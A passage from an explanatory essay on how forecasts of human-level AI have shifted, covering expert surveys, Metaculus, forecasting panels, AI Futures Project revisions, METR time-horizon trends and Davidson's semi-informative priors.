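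The study is evidence that twenty years is a popular answer, but most of the forecasts fell outside that range. It also doesn't follow individuals over time. If one person says in 1970 that AI will arrive in 1990, and another says in 1995 that it will arrive in 2015, neither has changed their mind. People who expect AI soon are also probably more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in a century.

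Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years, but people had often cited the comparison as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

### The survey dates since 2016

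Four AI Impacts surveys use the same definition of HLMI, which makes them the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed. Grace and colleagues give the forecast dates from the first three. Researchers answered the fourth in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast dates from that survey are in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio.

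| When researchers answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| mid-2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave a first estimate of 2059 for human-level AI, instead of 2060. It also reported that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Six years had passed in the meantime, so the expected date had moved only one or two years earlier.

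From 2016 to 2022, the slip rate for HLMI was close to 0. The expected date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by December 2024. Over the full eight and a half years, the slip rate was about −2.2, or −2.4 if the period is counted as eight years (2024 minus 2016).

The 2023 shift was probably real. It was statistically significant among respondents who named dates, and it was too large to be explained by the question's wording. Respondents who gave probabilities always put HLMI later than those who named dates, but in 2023 even they expected it in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new ones had similar opinions.

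However, the respondents are mostly different people in each survey, and few of those invited reply. For the latest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 were usable. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. The only group whose answers anyone has compared directly, the 49 people re-contacted in 2019, gave a date 14 years later than they had before.

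Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. In the 2022 survey, the 10 percent date moved four years later, to 2029, while the 50 percent date moved slightly earlier. In the 2023 survey, the 10 percent date moved two years earlier, to 2027.

### Tasks and jobs

In 2022, someone looking only at the question about jobs would have concluded that the expected date of human-level AI was receding quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their forecast for full automation of labour 28 years later, a slip rate of more than 4 years per calendar year. Since then, they have moved it 66 years earlier.

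As in 2016, researchers in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every job. They gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation only a 10 percent chance by 2037. Grace and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which appeared only with the HLMI question. That instruction seems unlikely to explain why the dates for a 50 percent chance are most of a century apart.

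The 56-year gap between the two dates implies that neither is a reliable estimate of when researchers would expect human-level AI if they thought it over. A five-year change in one date is small by comparison. The direction of change since 2022 is more believable, because both dates moved the same way, and a question that leads to later answers in one survey should do the same in the next.

Grace and colleagues also tried a third method. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it, then worked out how long the rest would take at the same rate. In 2023 the median answer was 19 years, closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for full automation.

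The date can also appear to recede only because surveys ask different questions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an even chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050, based on a poll in 2012 and 2013. A few years later, AI Impacts' respondents said 2061. But Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do *most* human professions as well as a typical person, a much easier standard than AI Impacts' requirement of every task.

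### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters predict when "weakly general AI" will arrive, defined as a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In August 2025 their median date was April 2027. In late July 2026 it was August 2028. The expected date therefore receded faster than time passed, at a slip rate of about 1.5 years per year.

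The expected date moved later during a year in which AI advanced quickly, and the wording of the question may be why. One system has to meet all four conditions, including an unusual form of Turing test and a game that laboratories no longer have much reason to work on. As with Angry Birds in the 2016 survey, AI could be capable of a task for years before anyone tries it. The later date could also mean that forecasters had been too optimistic about AI in general, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the date alone.

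Whether the date appears to recede also depends on the period chosen. In 2025 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noted that the expected wait on Metaculus for a more demanding version of general AI had fallen from 50 years to five in four years. That is a slip rate of about −10, meaning the expected date moved about ten years earlier with each year that passed. Counting from August 2025 instead, Metaculus forecasts show the date receding.

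### The 2026 expert panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when general AI would arrive. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute defined general AI as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with the panel itself judging whether AI had met that standard.

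Those dates also assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. If a forecaster gives it an 80 percent chance by 2100 and puts half of that chance before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent some time after 2050, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the panel seem to expect human-level AI sooner than it did.

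The panel's date is later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and ought to be harder. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles than people who build AI systems. The phrase "90th percentile in every occupation" may also have made people think of difficult jobs, as the question about full automation seems to do.

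Some researchers think human-level AI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22.3 percent said that artificial general intelligence already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, while 3.9 percent thought it could never exist. Cybernews defined the term as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, so the respondents disagreed about what today's systems can do as well as about the future. But a poll this small is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

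### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than anyone else discussed here, and in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved later after he began writing AI 2027. By the start of 2026, he expected an automated coder in late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date to mid-2028.

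The next big change came in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

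Five days later, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His date moved at least a year earlier in three months, a slip rate of −4 or lower.

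Outsiders can't check the evidence behind this revision. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying competitors could use it. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that people urgently need more and better evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also moved towards earlier dates but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

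The table compares current dates for different kinds of human-level AI. It includes Scott Alexander's forecast from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | spring 2026 | every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
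| Metaculus | July 2026 | four specific tests | 2028 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | replacing a company's AI researchers | 2027 |

### What a moving date can tell us

An expected date can recede without the forecaster making a mistake. Suppose someone thinks an event is equally likely in each of the next 40 years, so the median date is 20 years away. If ten years pass without the event, the forecaster spreads the probability over the remaining 30 years. The median is then 15 years away, which is five years later than the original median date. The slip rate is 0.5, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

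The expected date of an event can keep receding even when the forecasts are good. If an event has a 3.4 percent chance of happening each year, regardless of what came before, its median date is always 20 years away until it happens. A forecaster who says so every year is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast date moves back by one year per year, a slip rate of 1. So even if the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away were accurate, it wouldn't prove that the forecasts were bad, though it would be strong evidence against people who claimed to see steady progress towards a date.

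A forecast that moves earlier may not be more accurate, since the forecaster may be overreacting to the latest product. Repeated moves in one direction are also a bad sign, because a forecaster who expects next year's news to persuade them to choose an earlier date should choose it now. The researchers' date moved earlier by 13 years and then by five, which may mean that they were slow to recognize what language models could do. thezvi similarly argued in November that many people who changed their dates after METR's report should have done so months before.

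We also can't correct for this by extrapolating the slip. At −2.2, the wait shortens by 3.2 years each year, so the researchers' wait of about 17 years in December 2024 would end around 2030. But extrapolating would mean predicting how researchers will change their minds, and one burst of updating after ChatGPT is too little evidence for that.

Only outcomes can directly show whether the researchers' forecasts of human-level AI are accurate, and so far there has been one weak test. The researchers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. The test is weak because their forecast already gave that outcome a 90 percent chance.

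### Seventy years without success

The serious version of the joke is that people have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and have always failed, so they will probably keep failing. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out how strong this argument is in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long people had been trying, not how good AI systems had become.

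Each year counts as one attempt with an unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with some guess about the first year, say 1 in *N*, and lowers it after every failure. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Davidson's preferred starting guess was 1 in 300, based partly on how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. With 64 failed years by 2020, this gives a 4 percent chance by 2036. The table applies the formula to 2026, after 70 failed years.

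| Starting guess for one year | Chance next year | Chance by 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

Seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance from 50 percent to 1.4 percent for someone who started out expecting immediate success (the first row), but only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent for someone who started at 1 in 300. The low figures in the bottom rows therefore come almost entirely from the starting guess. The failures refute Simon's optimism, but they give someone who always thought the problem was hard very little reason to change their estimate.

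The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and they have far more computing power, so one recent year may count as much as hundreds of early ones. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation using research effort and computing power instead of years, and got higher probabilities. His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

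Suppose the total amount of research ever done doubles every seven years. The next seven years will then contain as much research as the previous seventy. In the 1-in-300 row, the starting guess carries about 4.3 times as much weight as the record of failure. If we keep that ratio but measure by research, the chance of success in the next seven years is 1 / (4.3 + 1 + 1), or 16 percent. Measuring by calendar years gives less than 2 percent.

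### Can measured trends replace the long record?

People usually answer the argument from past failures by saying that forecasters now have something to measure. Simon had no record of machines steadily improving at general work, whereas today's forecasters can plot METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider these, despite their flaws, the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Davidson's calculation deliberately ignores evidence of this kind, so the calculation can't be used to rebut that evidence.

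This reply is largely right, but forecasting a date from a trend requires an end point, which people still choose by judgement. In the April update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table shows when the horizon would reach one year and three years at each doubling time, starting from METR's figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 and counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

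| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years | end of 2029 | May 2031 |

His own date is earlier than any of these because he expects AI to speed up its own development. The calculation is simple, but neither METR nor anyone else has measured what horizon a machine needs to replace a programmer, let alone all other workers. Older forecasters had the same problem. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and expected a supercomputer to match the human brain by 2010. Computing power grew enormously, but matching his estimate of the brain's power wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

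Recent extrapolations have nevertheless tended to underestimate progress. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that AI had already exceeded that projection. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. That is a good reason to take trends seriously over a year or two, but human-level AI may need abilities that current benchmarks don't test.

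Alexander takes both arguments into account. He bases his forecast mainly on measured trends, and gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He assigns some probability to much later dates because he might be fundamentally wrong and some well-informed people expect slower progress.

The estimated chance of human-level AI by 2042 depends heavily on how much one trusts the trends. As a rough calculation, suppose the chance is 90 percent if the trends are a good guide and Davidson's 4 percent if they are not. Someone who gives the trends an even chance of being a good guide would then put the overall chance at 47 percent, almost the same as the surveyed researchers gave.
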